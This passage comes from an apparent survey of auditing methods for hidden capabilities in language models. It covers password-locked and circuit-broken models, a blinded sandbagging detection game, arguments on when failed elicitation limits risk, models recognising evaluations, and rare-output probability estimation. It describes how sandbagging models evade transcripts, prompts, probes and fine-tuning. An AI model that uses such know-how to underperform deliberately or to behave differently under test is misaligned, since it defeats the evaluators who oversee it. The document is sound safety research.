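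The same concern applies to attempts to undo sandbagging. Learned offsets are trained to make correct answers more likely, so training favors larger effects. The auditor can compare their effects with those of copying the same heads' full outputs from an honest run. A reference graft carries less risk because its direction is the difference between two averages, computed without such training. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, directions of that kind had about 0.9 times the effect of the whole state. But they tested only patches from one input into another, so their figures may not apply to other kinds of edit.

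The reference can miss hidden capabilities because it only shows what the network does on the two inputs being compared. If a component needs a trigger that neither input contains, copying its whole state will have no effect, even though the component has the capability.

### Tasks that random networks can perform

A learned input can also make a network perform a task it never learned. Elsayed and colleagues introduced this idea as adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker uses a simple learned transformation to make someone else's trained network perform a new task. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) went further and used networks whose internal layers were untrained.

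The experiment used two-layer transformers with random weights. The attention and neuron layers stayed frozen, and only the token embeddings, the position embeddings and the final step that produces the token scores were trained. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Task | Random layers, 1,024 numbers per vector | Random layers, 16 numbers per vector | Fully trained, 1,024 numbers per vector |
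|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 100% |
| Finding the value that followed a given marker | 100% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

The remainder task used sums that were not in the training data, so the embeddings had not just stored the answers. The same approach was poor at storing arbitrary facts. In narrower networks, with 128 numbers per vector, a model with random layers memorised only 4.5% of a table of random associations, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained model.

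Zhong and Andreas conclude that some capabilities are present before training and need only a suitable encoding of the inputs. But performance on the remainder task depended heavily on the encoding. The trained embeddings arranged the numbers in a circle, which suits arithmetic that wraps around after 198. When the researchers trained only the final step and left the embeddings random, accuracy on new sums was 0.4%. It is therefore just as reasonable to say that training supplied part of the skill and the random layers supplied the rest.

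*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a transformer with entirely random weights reproduce a Nadaraya–Watson estimator without any training. This standard statistical method predicts a value by averaging known examples, counting the most similar ones more heavily.

These results create a problem for broad definitions of capability. If a model is capable of anything it does reliably under some set of conditions, and those conditions can include any learned encoding, then a wide network with random weights can add ten-digit numbers. That may be true, but it doesn't help decide which safeguards a model needs. It is more useful to compare the trained model with an untrained one given the same help. If both reach the same score, the auditor has learned about the architecture and the optimiser but has found nothing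 that came from the model's training.

The comparison with a random model matters most for methods that adjust many values, such as training vectors to use in place of a prompt. It matters much less for ordinary text prompts, because rewording a prompt will not make a random language model answer chemistry questions.

### A set of controls

No single control rules out every false positive, so an auditor who has brought out a behaviour by optimisation should use several.

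| Control | False positive it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | Answers stored in the prompt, vector or weights | A skill learned from the demonstrations, or an inflated direction |
| Random target with an equal budget | A method strong enough to force arbitrary output | A general rule that is easier to learn than arbitrary answers |
| Untrained model | A skill supplied by the optimiser and the architecture | A new skill that builds on the trained model's other abilities |
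| Whole-state reference | An effect that the network does not produce on the inputs compared | Stored or newly taught answers, if the state being copied already contains them |

Suppose learned vectors raise a model's score on a chemistry exam from 25% to 70%. The auditor first tests the vectors on questions that were not used to train them or choose their settings. If the score falls back to 25%, the vectors had stored answers. If it stays at 70%, the auditor can rule out stored answers, but the vectors may still have taught the model a new rule.

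To make the random target, the auditor shuffles the correct answers among the training questions, then trains new vectors of the same size for the same number of steps. Researchers use similar control tasks for classifier probes. The auditor has to score the new vectors on the training questions, because no method could predict random answers to unseen questions. If the new vectors reproduce the shuffled answers perfectly, a high score with the correct answers on those questions is no evidence of knowledge. In Fort's experiments, for example, the optimiser succeeded even though every target was random.

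Next, the auditor repeats the search on a model with the same architecture and random weights. Success would mean the 70% does not depend on what the model learned in training. Failure is less informative, because the trained model might use its knowledge of English to learn chemistry from the demonstrations, which the random model could not do. An auditor who edits only some components can also randomise those components and leave the rest of the model intact, as Makelov and colleagues did with layer 8. Editing randomly chosen heads, as in the sandbagging experiments, tests instead whether the choice of heads matters.

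The whole-state reference requires a second run in which the model shows the behaviour, such as one with an honest prompt. Without that run, the auditor cannot tell how much of the effect the network would produce by itself, and has to rely more on finding an input that produces the behaviour without an edit.

A skill learned from the demonstrations is the hardest false positive to exclude, because it can pass all four controls. The best protection is to use demonstrations that could not have taught the skill, either because there are very few of them or because they come from another subject. If vectors trained only on history questions also raise the chemistry score to 70%, the chemistry knowledge must have been in the model already.

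## Testing the search on models with planted capabilities

When a search finds nothing, either the capability is absent or the search missed it. The auditor can learn how often the search misses by running it on models deliberately given a hidden capability. If it fails to find those capabilities, then finding nothing in the audited model is little evidence that the capability is absent.

### Updating on a failed search

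The introduction's formula for updating on a failed search assumed no false alarms. In practice, a search can also flag a model that has nothing to hide, for example because a new prompt happens to suit it. Let f be the false-alarm rate, which is the share of models without a hidden capability that the search flags anyway. With p and m again standing for the prior probability and the miss rate, the probability after a search that finds nothing is

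pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden capability, so p is 10%. A search that detects 80% of them misses 20. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it clears 855 of the other 900 models. Of the 875 models it clears in total, 20 have the capability, or about 2.3%. A search with the same false-alarm rate that detects only 30% misses 70, so 70 of the 925 models it clears have the capability, or about 7.6%, which is not much lower than the original 10%.

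The false-alarm rate has little effect on the value of a negative result. Raising it from 5% to 20% increases the chance that a model has the capability despite a negative result only from 2.3% to 2.7%. The rate matters much more when the search finds something. At 80% detection, a flagged model has the capability 64% of the time if the false-alarm rate is 5%, but only 31% of the time if it is 20%.

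The detection rate may be close to zero for some triggers, such as the longer passwords on which Graham and colleagues' searches failed. If another such search fails, an auditor has no reason to consider such a trigger less likely.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced password-locked models to measure how well elicitation works. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Each model's performance with the password was a known upper limit, which the researchers then tried to reach without it.

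The models wrote code, solved mathematics problems, explained mistakes in code and answered MMLU questions. On the first three tasks, which require long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer contains more information than a multiple-choice letter and is harder to memorise.

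Prompting did much worse. Worked examples in the prompt did not help, and neither did simple jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. Only prompts with elements very close to the password improved the answers. But the researchers warn against using these models to rate prompting methods, because they had made no special effort to lock the models against prompting.

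Fine-tuning on one domain usually unlocked others. The researchers trained the model on 512 demonstrations from a single domain, such as algebra, and tested it on all the locked domains. Performance was usually as high as when the demonstrations came from every domain, though results on MMLU varied by subject. In one experiment with a model locked on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of either task improved performance on both.

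Demonstrations even unlocked skills that had a different password. This result is a little less impressive because the locks were weaker when each domain had its own password, and the models already did better without a password. Demonstrations from a domain that the researchers had never locked were not very effective at unlocking the others.

Poor demonstrations left much of the skill hidden. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often stayed far below their ceiling, no matter how many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Good demonstrations can also fail if the model cannot imitate them well. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning on reference answers never reached the ceiling.

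An auditor who has no demonstrations but can recognise a good answer can instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining mistakes, but only if the locked model already succeeded sometimes. A model locked to imitate Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, produced too few correct solutions to learn from, and a model locked to output random tokens never improved.

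All these locks came from fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. The researchers therefore also trained small models from scratch on a toy task, applying a series of simple functions to four digits. Without the password, the models skipped half of the functions. Unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that had learned the whole task before they were locked, though the number was still small.

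### Tougher locks

A miss rate measured on one kind of locked model may not apply to another. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues tested elicitation on ordinary password-locked models and on tougher circuit-broken ones. According to Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning could recover the hidden capabilities, but steering failed on the circuit-broken models.

The reference grafts of Tan, Le and Williams-King show how much this can matter. A single graft had a miss rate of 100% on the circuit-broken models and 15% on the others. If we start from a probability of 10% and ignore false alarms, a failed graft leaves the probability of a circuit-broken lock at 10% but lowers it to 1.7% for the other kinds. The miss rate across all 48 models is 42%, but that figure depends on the mixture the researchers chose to build, and an auditor cannot know which mixture occurs naturally.

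### A blinded auditing game

In the studies above, the researchers knew which models were locked. Taylor and colleagues ran a harder test, in which a red team built models, some of which underperformed unless they received a password. A blue team had to identify these without knowing how the red team had made them. The blue team could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small reference model they knew to be harmless.

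The practice game and the final game each had its own five models, two sandbagging and three benign. The red team gave some of the models odd but harmless behaviors, such as switching languages, to test whether the blue team would raise false alarms. In the first phase of the final game, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary prompts and use classifier probes. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

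The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model in the final game was sandbagging. To classify a model correctly, the team had to give a sandbagging model at least 90% and a benign one at most 50%.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one computer-security test | 93% | 49% |
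| Baobab | Benign, with odd verbal habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of the reference model with inactive layers added | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while random guessing would get two or three right on average. In the first phase, they thought only Cedar was safe to deploy. The scoring rule probably encouraged them to exaggerate their confidence, but their ranking of the models was still wrong.

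Reading transcripts had worked fairly well in the practice game, where one sandbagging model sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. In the final game it revealed nothing suspicious about Cedar, whose wrong answers resembled those of a weaker model. It also led the blue team to suspect Yew, partly because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

Prompting was just as misleading. The blue team tried many system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unexpected improvements. Cedar improved less than both Yew and the reference model. Different benign models responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to normal behavior. However, prompting raised Oak's score on the security test by 8 percentage points, which led the blue team to flag it correctly.

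Probes trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements gave Cedar consistently high scores across many tests. They were arguably the best method in the first phase, but the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. The probes also responded to the harmless verbal habits in Baobab and Oak, and nobody found a clean way to correct for this. The probe for Oak's final layer did not work at all, which the blue team discovered by instructing Oak to underperform and checking whether the probe's score rose. This check is a small-scale version of testing a search on a planted case.

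Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a test was the most effective method. It raised Cedar's score above its score with the password. It also raised Oak's score on the security test by about 35 points, although the blue team ran out of time to try this and the researchers found it only afterwards. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning evidently did more than undo the password lock.

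Benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration.

Training on one test and measuring on another worked on Cedar, whose score on the security test rose by 17 points after training on a demonstration from the science questions. It did not work on Oak, which sandbagged on only one test, and the blue team concluded from the lack of improvement that Oak was benign. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests improved none of them. Hofstätter and colleagues had unlocked models that way, perhaps because their training data was closer to the tests. In later experiments, adding noise to the weights often improved performance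 whether or not the model was sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues state that the game provides no quantitative guarantees. They had ten models and a single blue team, which could not repeat the exercise once it knew the answers. In the first phase, the blue team flagged one of two sandbagging models and all three benign ones. Taken literally, those rates would mean that any unflagged model must be sandbagging. That conclusion is absurd, and it shows that five models are too few to estimate either rate well. Training on a single demonstration worked on all four sandbagging models, but this still leaves a lot of room for doubt, because a method that misses half of all sandbagging models would catch four out of four about 6% of the time.

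The researchers conclude from the false alarms that an auditor has to distinguish hidden skill from ordinary improvement to tell whether a model is sandbagging, but not to judge how dangerous it could be, because the higher score matters in either case. They therefore recommend that developers train models on the tests of dangerous capabilities, if this proves practical, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging.

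### Whether planted capabilities are typical

The main objection to these studies is that nobody knows how planted capabilities compare with natural ones. Planted ones may be easier to find, for several reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a locked model can follow one simple rule, to answer well only if the password is present, whereas a natural capability may depend on the context in more complicated ways. They also trained most of their models to do the task well before hiding the skill, which may have made the good answers unusually easy to recover. The weak answers imitated good ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point. Unlike a password lock, a model that underperforms to serve its own goals might also adapt to the auditor's methods.

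Other differences make planted capabilities harder to find. Cedar and Oak had learned directly when to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that had to work out when to underperform might reveal its intentions in that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues add that their models may have had no real concept of themselves as underperforming, and that probes might work better on a model that had one.

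The auditor can include this uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose a search detects 80% of planted capabilities, and the auditor thinks the rate for natural ones is equally likely to be 80% or 30%. The average detection rate is then 55%. With a prior of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability that the capability is present to 5%. It would lower it to 2.3% if the auditor were sure the rate was 80%.

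A method is more likely to work on a capability that nobody planted if it works on locks that differ in how researchers installed them, how many tasks they cover and how they change the model's internal states. Steering would not have worked across all of these locks.

### When failed elicitation limits risk

A test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper bound, and so must argue that the model would not do better in real use. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt and Roger carried out the password-locked study, sets out what such an argument requires in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*

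A developer can argue that sandbagging is unlikely by showing that the model cannot think of it as a strategy, that its scores fit the trend of earlier models, or that it does worse on harder problems in the usual way. Redwood Research also describes a dilemma for a sandbagging model. Its pattern of scores looks odd if it underperforms on a few tasks, but if it underperforms on many, the developer's ordinary efforts to improve it will probably remove the behaviour.

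Cedar underperformed on many tests without looking odd, because its scores were plausible for a weaker model. But nobody was trying to make Cedar more useful, as a commercial developer would have been. The dilemma therefore applies more strongly to broad sandbagging in a product than to a narrow case like Oak. It is also weaker for skills whose level is hard to predict, such as a model's ability to manipulate its own internal states to fool a probe.

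The other option is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This limits the risk only if the model would also underperform on the training questions and training then removes the behaviour. The first condition can fail when the model underperforms selectively. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, one of which measures whether the model will collude with copies of itself. A model that underperforms only on collusion would perform normally on the training tasks, so training would not correct the behaviour. The second condition can also fail, because a model may recognise that it did not write a demonstration, imitate it as well as it can, and underperform again when it writes its own answers.

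Some writers worry most about gradient hacking, in which a model strategically interferes with its own training. Redwood Research is more concerned about ordinary reasons for fine-tuning to fall short:

- Good demonstrations are expensive, and the developer may not have enough of them.
- A model may do best with methods that no person would use. In one set of tests of AI research, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate people could make them worse.
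- If people cannot do a task well or recognise a good answer, they cannot reward the model for one.
- A model that sandbags very rarely loses little in training, so training may leave the behaviour in place.
- Some abilities may not come from training on the task at all. A model might learn over a month of continuous work, for example, by extending what it learned to do over days. Developers who cannot train that ability directly may not be able to bring it out by training either.

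Another problem with reinforcement learning is that it can reward only the strategies a model tries. A model might deliberately avoid the best ones, though a person could often get around this by suggesting one.

Developers know from experience that a few examples can train a model to follow a simple rule such as "do not refuse requests". "Do not sandbag" is also a simple rule, which suggests that a few examples should remove sandbagging, whatever caused it. Redwood Research regards tests on varied planted models as a check on this prediction, and thinks success across them would be reasonably strong evidence even if none closely resembled a natural case. The one-demonstration results are encouraging, at least for tests with clear right answers.

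Researchers can verify that a method recovers a planted skill only if they have some other way to reveal it, such as a password. These tests therefore can't cover abilities that no known method brings out, because nobody can build a planted version of them.

### Tests of frontier models in 2026

Outside evaluators may have less access than the blue team did. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Doing so by testing alone would have required more hard tasks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests during 10 business days of access through an API that displayed the model's reasoning. Seeing the reasoning helps if a model thinks in words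 about underperforming, but not if it behaves like Cedar.

METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one task and on what Anthropic had told it. Anthropic's own evidence has sometimes been similarly indirect. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests by early 2026, so the company's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A survey is imprecise, but it draws on everyday work, where Redwood Research's dilemma makes broad sandbagging harder to sustain.

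Developers also use the simpler of the two methods Redwood Research describes, which is to prompt a "helpful-only" model. This is a version trained to comply with requests that the released model would refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports using one to measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. Using a helpful-only model rules out refusals as the cause of a low score, but not necessarily sandbagging aimed at a particular test.

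Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether models can work out their own circumstances and get around oversight. It treats failure as strong evidence that a model could not scheme successfully when deployed. This safety argument depends on the model having tried, so it needs a miss rate, like any other search.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations and tested it on examples of cheating that people had already identified. Because the monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on tests of more than 30 systems. According to CMS's summary of the report in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but there was no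 evidence yet that any did so spontaneously.

Realistic elicitation has its own dangers. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation to match the tools an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people's systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls, and resumed most evaluation work by October.

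A newer difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. Redwood Research had doubted that the models of its time could reason reliably about when to sandbag, which partly depends on noticing a test. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that Neo Research found the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

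Adding a line that describes a task as part of a benchmark seems to affect some models' behaviour more than others. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding such a line reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and a few days' work.

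*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well because they were being tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results in opposite directions.

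These experiments measured how models behaved, not whether they concealed a skill, but the same design would work for capabilities. An evaluator could give a model the same chemistry questions several times, describing them as a school exam, a customer's request or a test for dangerous knowledge. If the score fell only under the last description, the evaluator would have good reason to suspect that the model was deliberately performing below its ability, and would know which description to use when fine-tuning it.

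## Estimating how likely a behaviour is when no search has found it

If an auditor samples inputs at random instead of choosing them by optimisation, and sees no response, the auditor can put an upper limit on how often the response occurs. Statistical methods can also estimate probabilities far too small for ordinary sampling to detect. Both the limit and the estimates depend on the distribution of inputs that the auditor samples from.

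### What zero firings can rule out

If a neuron fires on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that it never fires on n independently drawn tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were any higher, the auditor would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing the neuron fire. A neuron that never fires in n samples therefore has a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on its firing rate.

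For a neuron that never fired in a survey of 20 million tokens, like the dead neurons in OPT, the upper limit on the firing rate is 1.5 times per 10 million tokens. It could still fire about 150 times in a billion tokens.

Even this limit is too optimistic, because tokens from the same document are not independent, so it is safer to count documents than tokens. Suppose the survey covers 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the neuron fires only in documents about one rare subject, 100 times in each. The auditor then has only 20,000 independent samples, and the limit is 1.5 in 10,000 documents. A billion tokens could include 150 documents on the subject and 15,000 firings, 100 times as many as the first calculation allowed.

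The 3/n limit also assumes that the auditor picked the neuron before looking at the data. In a survey of 500,000 neurons, some that fire more often than 3/n will stay silent by chance. To have 95% confidence in a limit for all of them at once, the auditor has to raise it to about 16/n, because ln(500,000/0.05) ≈ 16.

As with any survey, the limit holds only for the kind of text the auditor sampled, however large the sample.

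### Limits on the worst percentiles

Similar reasoning applies when the auditor measures a quantity, such as how far a circuit's output diverges from the full model's. To judge how bad the worst cases are, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derived an upper limit for a high percentile. Let x be the true percentile, so that a fraction p of all inputs fall below it. The auditor draws n independent samples, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the one with rank

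r = (p + ε)n, rounded up,

where ε is a safety margin. The probability that this sample is at least as large as x is

F(r − 1; n, p),

where F(k; n, p) is the binomial probability of at most k successes in n trials that each succeed with probability p. Here a "success" is a sample that falls below x. The chosen sample is too small only if at least r of the samples fall below x.

For the 95th percentile, with a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the auditor needs 1,282 samples and uses the 1,231st smallest. For the 99.9th percentile, with a margin of 0.0005 and 99.9% confidence, the auditor needs 31,236. A wider margin requires fewer samples. With a margin of 0.04, 59 are enough for the 95th percentile, and the auditor uses the largest. This is the 3/n rule again, since 3/59 is about 5%.

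These limits are also weaker when the samples are dependent. In the researchers' circuit tests, each input appears in 1,000 of the million pairs, so they suggest cautiously counting the pairs as only 1,000 independent samples. This gives 91.9% confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01. A million independently drawn pairs would give 98.9% confidence with a margin of 0.0005.

A limit on the 99.9th percentile allows behaviour on the remaining 0.1% of inputs to be arbitrarily bad. A component that responds to only one input in a million can therefore meet the limit however bad that response is.

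### Sampling where the behaviour is common

Counting cannot distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion unless the auditor can afford billions of samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the general problem low-probability estimation. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a yes-or-no property C of the model's output, the task is to estimate

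Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

using far fewer samples than it would take to see the behaviour. In their experiments, the property is that a chosen token receives the highest score. An auditor could instead ask whether a neuron's activation exceeds some level.

One solution is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the behaviour is more common and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the original probability of an input, q(x) its probability under the new distribution, and B(x) a number that is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if not. Then

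Pr[behaviour] = average of B(x) · p(x)/q(x), with x drawn from q.

Suppose a neuron fires exactly when an input contains a certain word, which appears in one input in a million. The auditor samples from a distribution in which half of the inputs contain the word. These inputs are 500,000 times as common as in the original distribution, so the auditor gives each one a weight of 1/500,000, or 2 in a million. The other half count as zero because the neuron doesn't fire on them. The average over all samples is therefore about one in a million, which matches the neuron's true firing rate.

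The difficulty is finding a good q without knowing the trigger. Wu and Hilton tried two ways, both based on gradients. The simpler method treats each position in the text separately and raises the probability of tokens that tend to increase the target's score. If sᵢ(x) is the estimated effect of token x at position i, the new probability is proportional to

pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T),

where a lower T concentrates the samples more strongly on promising tokens. This method fails if the behaviour depends on a combination, such as the last two tokens being the same.

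The other method can handle combinations because it scores whole inputs. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, and spends more time on inputs where the target's score is high. Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from GCG. They note that any method of searching for bad inputs can serve the same purpose, provided the auditor can calculate how much more likely the method makes each input.

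Importance sampling therefore has the same weakness as a search. If it never finds an input that produces the behaviour, its estimate is zero.

### Extrapolating from internal states

The probability of a behaviour can be easy to estimate even when finding an input that causes it is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

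Their method for exploiting internal states needs no trigger. It runs the model on n ordinary inputs and records the final state from which the model computes its token scores. It rescales these states so that the part along one important direction is uncorrelated with the remainder, then splits each state into those two parts. Combining every first part with every remainder gives n² artificial states. The estimate is the share of these for which the target token scores highest.

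For example, suppose the target wins only when both parts take unusual values, each of which occurs independently on one input in 10,000. The true probability is then one in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs will contain about 6.6 with an unusual first part and 6.6 with an unusual second part, but probably none with both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, of which about 43 have both unusual values, so the estimate is about one in 100 million.

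The method works only if the parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If the two unusual values never occurred together in the real model, the true probability would be zero, but the estimate would still be one in 100 million. The method also offers no advantage if the behaviour depends on only one of the parts.

For comparison, the researchers used a simpler method. They measured the gap between the target's score and the highest score on each input, fitted a normal curve to these gaps, and used its tail to estimate how often the target would score highest.

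### How the methods compared

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code, English words and Spanish words, and drew each token independently. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities and selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a budget of about 65,536 model calls per estimate, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these targets.

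If a is the actual probability and g the estimate, the loss is

a/g − ln(a/g) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The table shows average losses across the eight distributions.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
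| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Recombined states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

The best constant guess stands in for ordinary sampling, which cannot tell the targets apart on this budget. Both kinds of importance sampling did better than recombination, and the normal curve barely improved on the constant guess. In the largest model, the random walk was the better of the two kinds of importance sampling, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Its loss was still 1.48, the same as if every estimate were about 4 times too low or 11 times too high.

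The recombination method improved with many more samples but levelled off at a worse result than importance sampling, because more data cannot correct its false assumption of independence.

The ranking also depended on true probabilities that an auditor would not know. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and several methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets.

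### When an estimate is zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Their loss function accepts estimates of zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. For an actual probability a and an estimate g, it is

∫ (t − a)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = a to t = g.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when g is zero. When α = 1.5 and ε is negligible, the loss penalises an estimate ten times too low as much as one ten times too high. Larger values of α penalise underestimates more than overestimates, and α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss. Parulekar and Liu also weight each target so that the same relative error counts about equally for rare and very rare behaviours.

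They introduce a new estimator too, based on adaptive splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. The method uses the gap between the target token's score and that of its strongest rival, which is positive when the target wins. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on ordinary inputs, record its final states, and fit a probability distribution to them. Take 2,000 of the states as a starting population.
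2. Set a level that about 40% of the population exceeds, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 states again.
4. Move each state by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. The fitted distribution guides the steps, so the states stay reasonably typical of the model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches zero, and multiply together the shares that survived.

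If 40% of the states survive each round, 20 rounds correspond to a probability of 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. The method can therefore estimate the probability of very rare events with a population of only 2,000 states, without having to find a text that triggers the behaviour.

The table shows average losses for the three models, first with equal penalties (α = 1.5) and then with heavier penalties for underestimates (α = 2).

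| Method | Equal penalties: one, two and four layers | Heavier penalties: one, two and four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |
| Recombined states | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

Importance sampling, which won in 2024, came last because it often found no trigger and returned zero. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the recombination code, which improved recombination's results. Their comparison is closer to a real audit because it doesn't use the right answers to adjust the estimates. However, the penalty for returning zero depends on ε, so importance sampling's enormous losses partly reflect the choice of ε.

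Adaptive splitting ranked first when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, though only narrowly in the two-layer model. Recombination ranked first when underestimates were penalized more. Recombination tends to overestimate. Adaptive splitting is more accurate overall, but its errors vary more from target to target, and some of its estimates are far too low.

The choice of loss can reverse the ranking of two estimators. Suppose one estimator is always ten times too high, and another is exactly right on nine targets out of ten but 1,000 times too low on the tenth. If the loss is the squared error in the base-10 logarithm of the probability, the first has an average loss of 1 and the second 0.9, so the second ranks higher. Under Wu and Hilton's loss, the first averages 1.4 and the second about 99.

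An auditor should therefore prefer an estimator that errs upwards when deciding whether a dangerous behaviour is rare enough to ignore, but may prefer the less biased one when choosing which of many behaviours to investigate, since false alarms use up time. Adaptive splitting also took about 300 to 400 times as long per target as recombination, so it makes sense to use recombination first and reserve splitting for the behaviours that matter most.

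The advantage of adaptive splitting is less certain than it looks in the table. A target with a true probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference samples, so the reference estimate of its probability has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed targets with fewer than 20 appearances, adaptive splitting no longer consistently beat recombination under equal penalties. Its advantage was clearest on the rarest targets that remained.

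The method's accuracy also depends on the fitted distribution. In a test on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, a normal distribution made 92% of the estimates at least 1,000 times too low. The researchers' usual distribution, which allows more extreme values, reduced this to 8%. Some of the states the method visits may not correspond to any text, so it may also count behaviour that no input can produce.

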